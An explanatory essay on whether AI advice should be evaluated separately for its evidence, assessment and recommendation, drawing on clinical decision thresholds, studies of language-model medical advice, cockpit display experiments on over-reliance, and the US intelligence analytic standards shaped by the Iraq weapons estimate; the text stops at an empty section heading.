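# Judging AI advice separately for its information and for its recommendations

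## The evidence, assessment and recommendation in a piece of advice

People increasingly consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems before making decisions. Radiologists use them to help read scans, intelligence analysts use them with reports, and members of the public ask chatbots questions. The system gives advice, but the person still makes the decision. The system can find facts that the person lacked, and it can also weigh those facts and propose a conclusion or an action. It is an open question whether these two kinds of help should be evaluated and overseen separately, and what happens to people who need only the facts but also accept the conclusion.

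### One answer, three parts

Suppose a person with a sore throat has a standby prescription for antibiotics and asks a chatbot whether to start taking them. The chatbot lists the symptoms that matter and summarises two studies of patients with similar symptoms. It puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 20%. Finally, it advises the person to start the antibiotics.

The symptoms and studies are *evidence*, meaning the facts, documents or readings that an adviser finds and passes on. The 20% is an *assessment*, the adviser's view of what is true or likely, given the evidence. "Start the antibiotics" is a *recommendation*, the action or decision the adviser says to take. The assessment and recommendation together are the adviser's *judgment*.

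Each part can be wrong even if the others are right, and each needs a different kind of check. A reader can check the evidence by looking up a cited study to see whether it exists. An assessment that a sore throat has a 20% chance of being the infection can't be checked from one case, but across many such cases about one person in five should have it. Checking the recommendation also requires knowing something about the person who asked.

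### How values get into a recommendation

Suppose the 20% is exactly right, and that two people, A and B, have the same symptoms and receive the same answer. A needless course of antibiotics counts as 1 unit of harm. A has had serious complications from such an infection before and rates the harm of missing one at 9. B is in good health, can see a doctor the next day, and rates it at 2. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that treating a real infection works perfectly and does no harm.

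Treatment is needless 80% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for both people. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for A and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for B.

| | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of waiting | Decision threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.10 | Treat |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 | Wait |

The *decision threshold* is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. At the threshold the two choices cost the same, so (1 − p) × cost of false alarm = p × cost of miss. Solving for p gives:

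threshold = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

The threshold is 1/10 for A and 1/3 for B. If the probability is 20%, a chatbot that recommends antibiotics to everyone serves A well but leaves B worse off by 0.4. Recommending that everyone wait would leave A worse off by 1.0. Neither policy involves a factual mistake. A recommendation fitted to the wrong person does harm only when the probability falls between the two thresholds, since at 5% both people should wait and at 50% both should treat.

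This way of reasoning has been part of medicine for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of a test and derived two thresholds, one for when to start testing and one for when to treat without testing. A's numbers match an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019). A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. A patient with school-age children might want a lower threshold, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures a higher one. Vickers and colleagues also point out that a predicted risk of 40% is useless for a decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. Somebody has to supply a threshold before an assessment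 can become a recommendation.

A designer who sets a risk threshold without considering the harm of each kind of error still makes an assumption about how those harms compare. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of a missed cancer at 95, the harm of needless surgery at 5, and the harm that remains when doctors find and treat a cancer at 15. Treating a real cancer therefore prevents 80 units of harm, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A designer who minimises the number of misclassified patients arrives at 31%, because that rule treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. Using the same risk estimates, the model catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours at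 the 6% threshold, compared with 88% and 85% at the 31% threshold.

Nobody writes the threshold down in a language model, but the outputs reveal something like one. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the case of a short boy with low growth hormone. The model recommended hormone treatment when prompted to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when prompted to answer as a health insurer's representative.

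Models also recommend different things when nobody assigns them a role. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two patient cases with no stated preferences and had each model rate its recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When Basu added a sentence about what the patient wanted, every model's output acknowledged it, but the ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. This was a pilot with one run per condition and self-assigned scores, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

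In a larger test, reported in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Over ten repetitions of each question, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases, and the variation in its answers was almost unrelated to disagreement among the physicians. Most models' priorities among patient autonomy, benefit, avoidance of harm and justice lay within the range found among the physicians. The worry is that many patients consulting one model would all get advice based on the same priorities, which would vary if they saw different doctors.

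### Why more information should help, and why it sometimes does not

If a recommendation may reflect someone else's view of how bad each outcome would be, one remedy is to give the user the evidence and the assessment and let them decide. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s supports this remedy for an ideal user. It compares signals, meaning anything informative about the state of the world. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by summarising it, dropping detail or adding random noise. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that anyone who updates beliefs correctly does at least as well with the original as with the garbled version, whatever their prior beliefs and however bad they consider each outcome. This is because someone with the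 original can always produce the garbled version and act on that.

A recommendation alone can leave out information a user needs, as B's case shows. Suppose the chatbot's assessments are 5%, 20% and 50%, equally often, and it recommends treatment at 20% and 50%, which suits A. B knows all this. From the word "treat", B can infer only an average probability of 35%, which is just above B's threshold, so B treats. B's expected loss is 0.47 per case, compared with 0.33 if B had the percentages. A's expected loss is the same either way, because A would make the same decisions with the percentages.

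*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same logic to the explanations that often accompany AI output. A perfectly rational user who already has the case details and the AI's recommendation gains nothing from an explanation derived from them.

The theorem does not rank every pair of signals. In many pairs, neither signal is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the decision. Some signals can be ranked, however. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared several image-recognition models and found one more informative than the rest for every decision problem. The theorem also covers only summaries of what the user receives. A chatbot's 20% may draw on patterns in its training data that no list of studies conveys, in which case the assessment contains information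 that is missing from the evidence the user was given.

The larger difficulty is that people do not use signals perfectly. They run out of time and attention. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task demands more than users can process, they may accept a model's output without checking it. A long file of evidence can then be less useful to a reader than one good sentence. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models this problem with a well-meaning adviser and a user who needs effort to process information. In the model, full disclosure is always best when there are only two possible states, such as infected or healthy. With three or more, the user may focus on the wrong distinctions, and the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding information.

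People also misjudge how much a second opinion adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor and an AI screening for a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. Each detects 70% of cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. One positive flag implies a 6.5% chance of disease, and two imply 83.1% if they rest on independent evidence. If both flags come from the same shadow on an X-ray, the second adds little, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident. Amin and colleagues prove that this mistake can leave a person worse off with an informative AI signal than with no signal. The signal's *informational value* (how much it would improve a decision if used as well as possible) is then positive, but its *realised value* (how much it actually improves the decision)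 is negative.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following the adviser when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have alone. *Under-reliance* means failing to use the adviser when it is right. Both terms describe behavior rather than trust, since a person can distrust a system and still copy its answer to save time.

Researchers count these errors in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted any final decision that followed wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was already wrong and the advice changed nothing. Another ten recorded the person's answer before the advice arrived, and counted over-reliance only when someone switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. The definition of over-reliance above uses this stricter rule.

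Guo and colleagues object that counting right and wrong acceptances can produce contradictory diagnoses. In several experiments, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, yet by the usual count their main problem was accepting its errors. Guo and colleagues instead consider only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare how often the person sides with the AI with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker would. They then distinguish the loss due to siding with the AI too often or too rarely from the loss due to siding with it in the wrong cases. A doctor who overrules the AI in the right share of disagreements, but picks the wrong ones, suffers only the second loss.

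All of these measures need a standard for what counts as good advice. The facts eventually provide one for an assessment, at least over many cases, but they are not enough for a recommendation. At 20%, "treat" is good advice for A and bad advice for B, so complying with it is sensible for A but a mistake for B.

### Four answers

Some would have evaluators and overseers treat the parts of advice separately, scoring evidence, assessment and recommendation each by its own test and setting rules for each. Their best argument is that separate scores show developers what to fix. B lost 0.4 because of advice whose evidence and probability were both faultless. A single mark for the whole answer would reflect that loss but not show which part caused it, and a developer might respond by looking for better studies when the fault lay in the threshold.

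Others reply that the parts cannot be separated, because selecting facts is itself a judgment. A chatbot that cites a study on the complications of untreated infection but omits one on the side effects of antibiotics steers the user without recommending anything. In a benign example of such steering from the model by Lipnowski and colleagues, a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam presents some clear-cut answers as uncertain so that the student attends to what matters more. Philosophers also dispute whether expert advice can be free of values.

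A third group would score only the final decision. Patients care whether they get the right treatment, and a good account of the evidence, a good assessment and a good recommendation do not guarantee that. Amin and colleagues show that an AI can improve on a standalone benchmark by getting better at things its user already knows, so the user gains almost nothing. Accuracy of the final decision was already the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of the 22 studies.

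The last answer is to take the recommendation wherever the AI judges better than the person. In many of the experiments that Guo and colleagues cite, a human and an AI together did worse than the AI alone, although most advisory systems are built in the hope of *complementarity*, where the pair does better than either alone. In the model by Amin and colleagues, if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, leaving the decision to the AI eventually gives the best results, regardless of how much its information overlaps with theirs. A recommendation fitted to A's own costs also saves A from doing the arithmetic, and A loses nothing by following it.

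## Cockpit displays that report and displays that command

Aviation engineers were choosing between displaying information and displaying recommendations long before people asked chatbots for advice. A *status display* shows a pilot what is wrong, such as ice on the tail, while a *command display* shows the pilot what to do about it. Since about 1990, researchers have compared the two in simulators, deliberately making the displays wrong some of the time to see how people cope.

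### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the usual vocabulary for this work. To provide an objective basis for deciding which tasks to automate and how far, they divided what a machine can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They gave each stage its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine can diagnose a fault with no human help and still leave the response entirely to the operator.

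Aircraft icing shows how the stages differ. Ordinary ice sensors detect ice but not its effect on how the aircraft flies, which pilots find hard to sense. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) discusses an accident near Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. The aircraft's recorder logged 96 quantities, including the positions of control surfaces. Investigators used these data to work out the cause, but the crew had none of that information in real time. The paper proposes a system that would estimate the effect of ice during the flight and, in severe cases, adapt the flight controls itself.

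| Stage | Example with icing | Part of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Read the ice sensors, airspeed and control positions | Evidence |
| Analysing information | Conclude that the ice is on the tail | Assessment |
| Selecting a decision | Show the pilot how to recover | Recommendation |
| Acting | Adjust the controls | None, since the machine is no longer advising |

A status display usually gives an assessment, because it names the fault and leaves out the readings behind it. Most of the experiments below therefore compare an assessment alone with an assessment plus a recommendation. They do not test evidence-only assistance, which gives the user the machine's findings without its conclusion. In a talk hosted by NASA, Wickens also combined evidence and assessment when he reduced the four stages to two for simplicity: "what's going on" and "what do we do?"

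### Wrong advice about ice

In an early experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked people to identify aircraft with an imperfect aid. Some saw the aircraft's status, some saw a recommendation and some saw both. The aid's errors did more damage when it gave a recommendation than when it gave the status alone.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises a more realistic test that Sarter and Schroeder ran in 2001. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches that involved icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The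 loss was greater with the command display, and also greater when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to pilots following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

This is over-reliance in the strict sense, at least for the groups as a whole. But a wrong diagnosis alone was enough to cause it. Removing the command reduced the harm from the aid's errors but did not eliminate it.

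Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. That is stricter than their results require, because a command display that is rarely wrong could still do better on average. Suppose that, compared with a status display, a command display prevents 1 extra unit of harm on each flight where it is right and causes 20 extra units where it is wrong. If it is wrong on a share *f* of flights, the two displays do equally well when (1 − *f*) × 1 = *f* × 20. This gives:

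break-even error rate = gain when right / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

With these invented numbers, the rate is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the command display is better below it. A designer therefore needs to know both how often the aid fails and how badly people do when it fails. Experiments like this one measure only how badly people do.

Manzey and colleagues also summarise a 2007 study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, which found a similar pattern in military command decisions. The study compared an aid that organised information with three that supported the decision to different degrees. All four helped when accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best option.

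Manzey and colleagues expected the same result in their experiment but did not get it. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated space capsule life-support system that could malfunction in nine ways. One group worked without an aid. A second group received an automatic diagnosis of each fault, and a third received the diagnosis with a list of actions to take. For the fourth group, the aid also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. Students with an aid performed better and reported less workload than those without. But they showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output without properly weighing other information. This bias was no weaker in the group that received only a diagnosis.

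One possible reason is that each malfunction had its own repair order in a menu, so a student who believed a wrong diagnosis would probably order the wrong repair whether or not the aid recommended it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the location of the ice also largely determines what a pilot should do, and the command display still caused extra harm in that case. Pilots on approach have less time to think, which may explain the difference.

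The same simulation also shows that easy access to the evidence may not help much. For most faults, a student could check the diagnosis by clicking on two to four readings. Yet in two earlier experiments with this task, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. All but a few of them had skipped at least one necessary check. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people skipped some of the readings, some discounted what they saw, and some looked without taking it in. A single failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. In the earlier work, people who had seen the aid fail in training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked.

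### A suggested route past bad weather

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, came closer to separating all three parts of advice. Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator at Delft University of Technology from one target to the next, avoiding circular areas of bad weather. They had limited reserve fuel, so a shorter route was a better one. Each pilot flew with three different map displays:

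- The plain display showed the helicopter, the targets and the weather.
- The constraint display added an area containing every safe place to make a single turn, with ellipses marking how many extra kilometres each turn would cost. The pilot chose the route.
- The advisory display added the shortest safe route with a single turn, already drawn on the map.

The displays correspond roughly to evidence, assessment and recommendation. Both the constraint display and the advisory display used an algorithm that checked about 20,000 possible turning points. The researchers deliberately gave it two blind spots. It never considered routes with two turns, so it missed a shortcut through a gap between two areas of bad weather. It also ignored any bad weather that appeared during the flight, although the pilot's map showed it. Each pilot faced both situations with each display.

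| Pilots choosing the best route | Plain display | Constraint display | Advisory display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through a gap | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| New area of bad weather | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The advisory display showed everything the plain one did, so by Blackwell's theorem an ideal pilot could not have done worse with it. In these situations, however, the actual pilots did worse with the suggestion than without it.

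The comparison with the constraint display is more informative because both displays used the same algorithm and had the same errors. The area of safe turning points and the suggested route both left out the gap, yet seven of eight pilots found it with the constraint display and only two with the advisory display, so the form of the advice made the difference. Friesen and colleagues suggest that pilots kept thinking about the layout of the weather when they had to choose a route, but could skip that step when they were given a finished one. When new weather appeared across the suggested route, pilots could not simply follow it, but half still went around on the side it indicated, which was the longer way.

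The study had only eight pilots, and its evidence is firmer for the gap than for the new weather, where the difference between displays did not reach the researchers' corrected threshold for statistical significance. The algorithm was also bound to fail in both situations. The advisory display did help on the course without surprise weather, where pilots using it never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the remaining course, compared with four overestimates with the plain display and five with the constraint display. But on the leg where the new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots included in this analysis overestimated their range with the advisory display, compared with one with the constraint display and none with the plain one.

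The pilots liked the advisory display best. They rated it well above the plain map in the flights with new weather, where its suggestion was clearly wrong, and most did not realise they had chosen worse routes. A developer who relied on user ratings would have picked the display that led to the worst decisions. One pilot complained that with the constraint display "you must calculate and do too much". That complaint deserves some weight, because the constraint display produced no more good decisions than the plain map and was harder to learn.

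### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different *degrees of automation*, meaning how many of the four stages a machine handled and how fully. They were testing the lumberjack effect, which *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, sums up as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The prediction is that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails.

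The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by performance, counting two conditions as tied unless their performance differed significantly. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, and averaged it over the experiments. Tau is +1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

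| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and where it is heading. The researchers also looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated condition moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. They concluded that failures are most likely to cause harm once automation crosses this line between assessment and recommendation.

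The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students had trouble returning to manual control if their aid had been carrying out the repairs itself, but not if it had only given recommendations.

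In this meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the aid stopped working and people had to do the task themselves, not that it kept working but gave bad advice. The researchers counted acceptance of wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, a measure on which the overall trend was weaker. They included Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, one of the clearest tests of wrong advice, only as a result about performance while the automation worked.

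In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, people whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only made recommendations. They also coped better when the aid later broke down. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice affected the results.

### The dispute over control rooms

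The best-known critics of the lumberjack effect are Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Those four had inconsistent results. In one of them, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation was unrelated to any of the outcomes. They accept that the meta-analysis may predict what happens in simple laboratory tasks, but see little evidence that it applies to complex work.

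They then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews operated a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, using a computer system that automated their written procedures to four different degrees. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve failed to close. With more automation, the crews were no worse at handling the failure and had better situation awareness.

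Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed but the computer system supporting the crew had not. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important rather than what those readings were. With eight crews, the experiment might have missed real differences in performance, and it did not measure performance during normal operation. The operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much greater statistical power, and again found no effect on response time or task performance.

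For advice, the objection about the valve matters most. The experiment is reasonable evidence that expert crews can hand more of a procedure to a computer without losing track of the plant. It doesn't show what those crews would do with a wrong instruction, because the computer did not give them one. In the experiments with icing and bad weather, qualified pilots did get wrong advice, and many followed it. Those experiments were small, but they are a reason to doubt that expertise alone solves the problem.

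The critics also question whether designers can use the stages at all. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines had written, and later dropped, policies based on a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots could switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations, which did not fit into a single hierarchy. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the framework and argues that adjustments can make it more useful to designers.

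### From displays to language models

These experiments support judging a recommendation separately from the assessment behind it. With the helicopter displays, the same imperfect algorithm did far more harm when it produced a finished route than when it showed the options. An evaluator who tested only the algorithm would have given both displays the same score. Removing recommendations may not solve the problem, however, because people in the icing and life-support experiments also acted on wrong diagnoses.

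The size of these effects probably does not carry over to language models, because the aids had narrow outputs. An icing display indicated one of two places, and the life-support aid indicated one of nine faults. A designer could remove the recommendation without changing anything else. A chatbot may mix evidence, assessment and recommendation in one sentence, and a user who receives only the evidence can ask for the recommendation in the next message. Experiments in which fact-checkers see a language model's evidence, its verdict or both are a closer test for language models.

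Many of these tasks also involved time pressure. Someone asking a chatbot about a medicine often has an hour to look for a second source, unlike a pilot with ice on the wings. The extra time should make unwarranted acceptance less common, but only if people use it. The students with the life-support system often didn't check readings that were a few clicks away.

Error rates are even harder to transfer. In a simulator, the experimenter decides when the aid will be wrong, and participants can learn how it tends to fail. Friesen and colleagues gave their algorithm simple limits so that pilots would understand them quickly. They assumed, but did not test, that a system with less clear limits would do more harm. A language model's error rate varies with the subject and the wording of the question, so nobody can calculate a single break-even rate for it as they could for an icing display.

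Finally, the people in these experiments could check the machine without relying on its advice. The pilots could feel the aircraft or see the weather on the map, and the students could call up the readings. Someone who asks a chatbot for the evidence on a question may have only the evidence it selects. If they don't look for other sources, an error in that selection can mislead them even if the chatbot recommends nothing.

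## The US intelligence rule that separates information from judgment

Since 2007, a written rule has required US intelligence analysts to keep what their sources reported separate from what they themselves conclude. The rule addresses the situation of a reader such as the president, who usually has nothing to check a report against, because the sources are secret and the report contains only what analysts chose to pass on.

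### The nine standards

The rule is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which applies to all US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, first issued the directive in 2007 and revised it in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has had only administrative amendments since. The directive requires analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, to use all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft standards". Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, lists the one-word names analysts use for these standards.

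| Standard | What a report should do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgments |
| Distinguishing | Separate underlying information from assumptions and judgments |
| Alternatives | Consider other explanations and outcomes |
| Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and the implications |
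| Logic | Argue clearly and logically |
| Consistency | Explain whether judgments have changed since earlier reports |
| Accuracy | Make accurate judgments |
| Visual | Use graphics where they help |

The distinguishing standard separates information, assumptions and judgments. A satellite photograph of 40 trucks at an army base is information. An analyst's belief that the army uses such trucks only to carry missiles is an assumption, and the conclusion that the army is probably moving missiles is a judgment. The directive uses "judgment" to mean an assessment, not a recommendation. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it were wrong. A reader who knows that the same trucks also carry grain can then discount the conclusion without seeing the photograph.

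The sourcing standard partly makes up for the reader's inability to check. Analysts should describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as the age of the information, whether the source had real access to it, and any motive to mislead. The directive also encourages analysts to summarize briefly which sources matter most to the main conclusions.

Analysts should still give readers both the evidence and their assessment of it, and label which is which. Under the accuracy standard, they should give every judgment that would be useful and should not avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong.

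### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities.

| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, or remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, or improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, or probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, or highly probable |
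| 95–99% | Almost certain, or nearly certain |

The scale stops one reader from taking "probable" to mean 55% and another 95%, but it discards detail. In the antibiotics example, the healthy patient B had a decision threshold of 33%. "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so B could not tell from it whether to take the drug.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how solid the basis for the estimate is. An estimate of 20% might come from a thousand similar cases or from one informant. Someone who has to act immediately should treat the two estimates alike. The difference matters to someone who can wait, because one new report could greatly change the estimate based on one informant but would hardly change the other. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

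This part of the rule has worked badly. Researchers at National Intelligence University found that most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for each, in a study that ODNI (2024) released five years after its completion. All put the most weight on sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The ban on combining likelihood and confidence was a response to senior readers' complaints that the combination confused them, but the confusion continued after 2015.

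The researchers trace the problem to the concepts themselves, since good sources and sound reasoning raise both probability and confidence. In their example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then reports low confidence in that judgment. They call this combination nonsensical, even when it is split across two sentences. Probability and confidence can differ in the middle of the probability scale. For example, anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

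### How a tanker truck became a chemical arsenal

The rule grew out of the agencies' mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. In October 2002, as Congress debated war with Iraq, they concluded in a joint report, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons and had probably stocked at least 100 metric tons, possibly as much as 500. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no substantial stockpile and no credible sign that production had resumed after 1991, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry the president ordered.

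The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces the chemical weapons claim back through its stages:

1. Analysts noted the presence of a particular tanker truck, which they considered a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely because of the truck, they assessed that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in spring 2002.
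3. Largely because of that assessment, they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and built up a stockpile.

The truck was the only evidence. The committee calls this process "layering" and accepts that it can be legitimate if analysts carry the uncertainty of each layer into the next. As an invented example, if each of the three inferences (from the truck to weapons activity, from there to shipments, and from shipments to production) had a 70% chance of being right if the one before it was right, and nothing else supported the conclusion, the conclusion's probability would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. On the directive's scale, three "likely" steps would lead to an "unlikely" conclusion. Readers of the estimate could not do this kind of calculation because the analysts did not make clear that one assessment rested on another.

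In the secret estimate, the sentence about production began with the label "We assess that". The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped that label and stated flatly that Baghdad had begun renewed production. It also dropped an admission that there was "little specific information" about the stockpile, though it kept the word "probably" in that sentence.

The official in charge of the public version told the committee that he had asked his staff to avoid "we" purely for style, because the paper might appear without a named author and "we" would then refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made it clear that everything under it was an assessment. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. It pointed out that a 1998 paper on the same subject had almost entirely avoided "we"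 but kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

A rule about labels addresses the second of these errors better than the first. "We assess" marks a sentence as an inference but doesn't show how many other inferences it rests on. To show that, an analyst has to set out the assumptions and explain how the uncertainty adds up, which takes much more work than adding a label.

### From the 2004 act to the directive

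Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also addressed the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act created ODNI and required regular reviews of finished reports. Reviewers had to check, among other things, whether analysts properly distinguished the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. The 2007 directive expanded the act's short list of checks into eight standards, and the 2015 revision raised the number to nine.

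The principle was old. The Senate committee notes that Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced national estimates from 1952 to 1967, wrote in 1964 that readers should be able to tell certain knowledge from reasoned judgment. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reviews work by several scholars who therefore argue that the standards added little to existing practice. Some of them blame policymakers more than analysts for the failures. But analysts had known the principle for almost 40 years when they broke it in the Iraq estimate, so the more important change may have been that somebody now checks whether they follow it.

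### Assessing without recommending

US intelligence agencies also distinguish between saying what is likely and saying what to do. ODNI's *Objectivity*, a public statement of the agencies' role, says that the intelligence community "does not make policy recommendations". The directive is less absolute. It forbids analysts to shape an assessment to promote a policy, but it also asks them to address "factors affecting opportunities for action". An analyst may therefore point out that a foreign leader is vulnerable to sanctions, but should not urge the president to impose them.

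Kent made the classic case for this line in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), which Davis (1992), in *Analysis and Policy*, calls probably the most influential book ever written on US intelligence analysis. Kent wanted analysts close enough to policymakers to know which questions mattered, but not so close that they lost their objectivity. If asked, analysts could compare policymakers' options but not say which was best. Besides leaving the decision to policymakers, this limit helps protect the assessment, because an analyst who has backed a policy has a reason to favour evidence that supports it.

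The political scientist Willmoore Kendall reviewed the book the same year and objected that Kent treated the future as something to predict, when the point of foreign policy is to change it. Kendall thought intelligence should help elected leaders see where American action could make a difference.

Kendall's objection has force because many forecasts depend on what the reader does. Suppose the chance that one country invades another is 60% if the United States does nothing, 40% if it threatens sanctions and 25% if it sends troops. An analyst who reports only that an invasion is "likely" leaves out what a president most needs to know, which is how each response would change that chance. The analyst can give all three figures and still keep to Kent's separation of information from recommendations, since the choice also depends on how bad an invasion would be compared with the harm from sanctions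 or from sending troops. But the analyst's selection of which options to estimate can still influence the decision, because a president who never sees an estimate for negotiation is less likely to try it.

Keeping analysts separate from policy also does not prevent bad assessments. Neither the Senate committee nor the WMD Commission found evidence that political pressure had caused the errors about Iraq. They blamed, among other things, the analysts' presumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, which led the analysts to treat missing evidence as proof of concealment.

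### Scoring compliance

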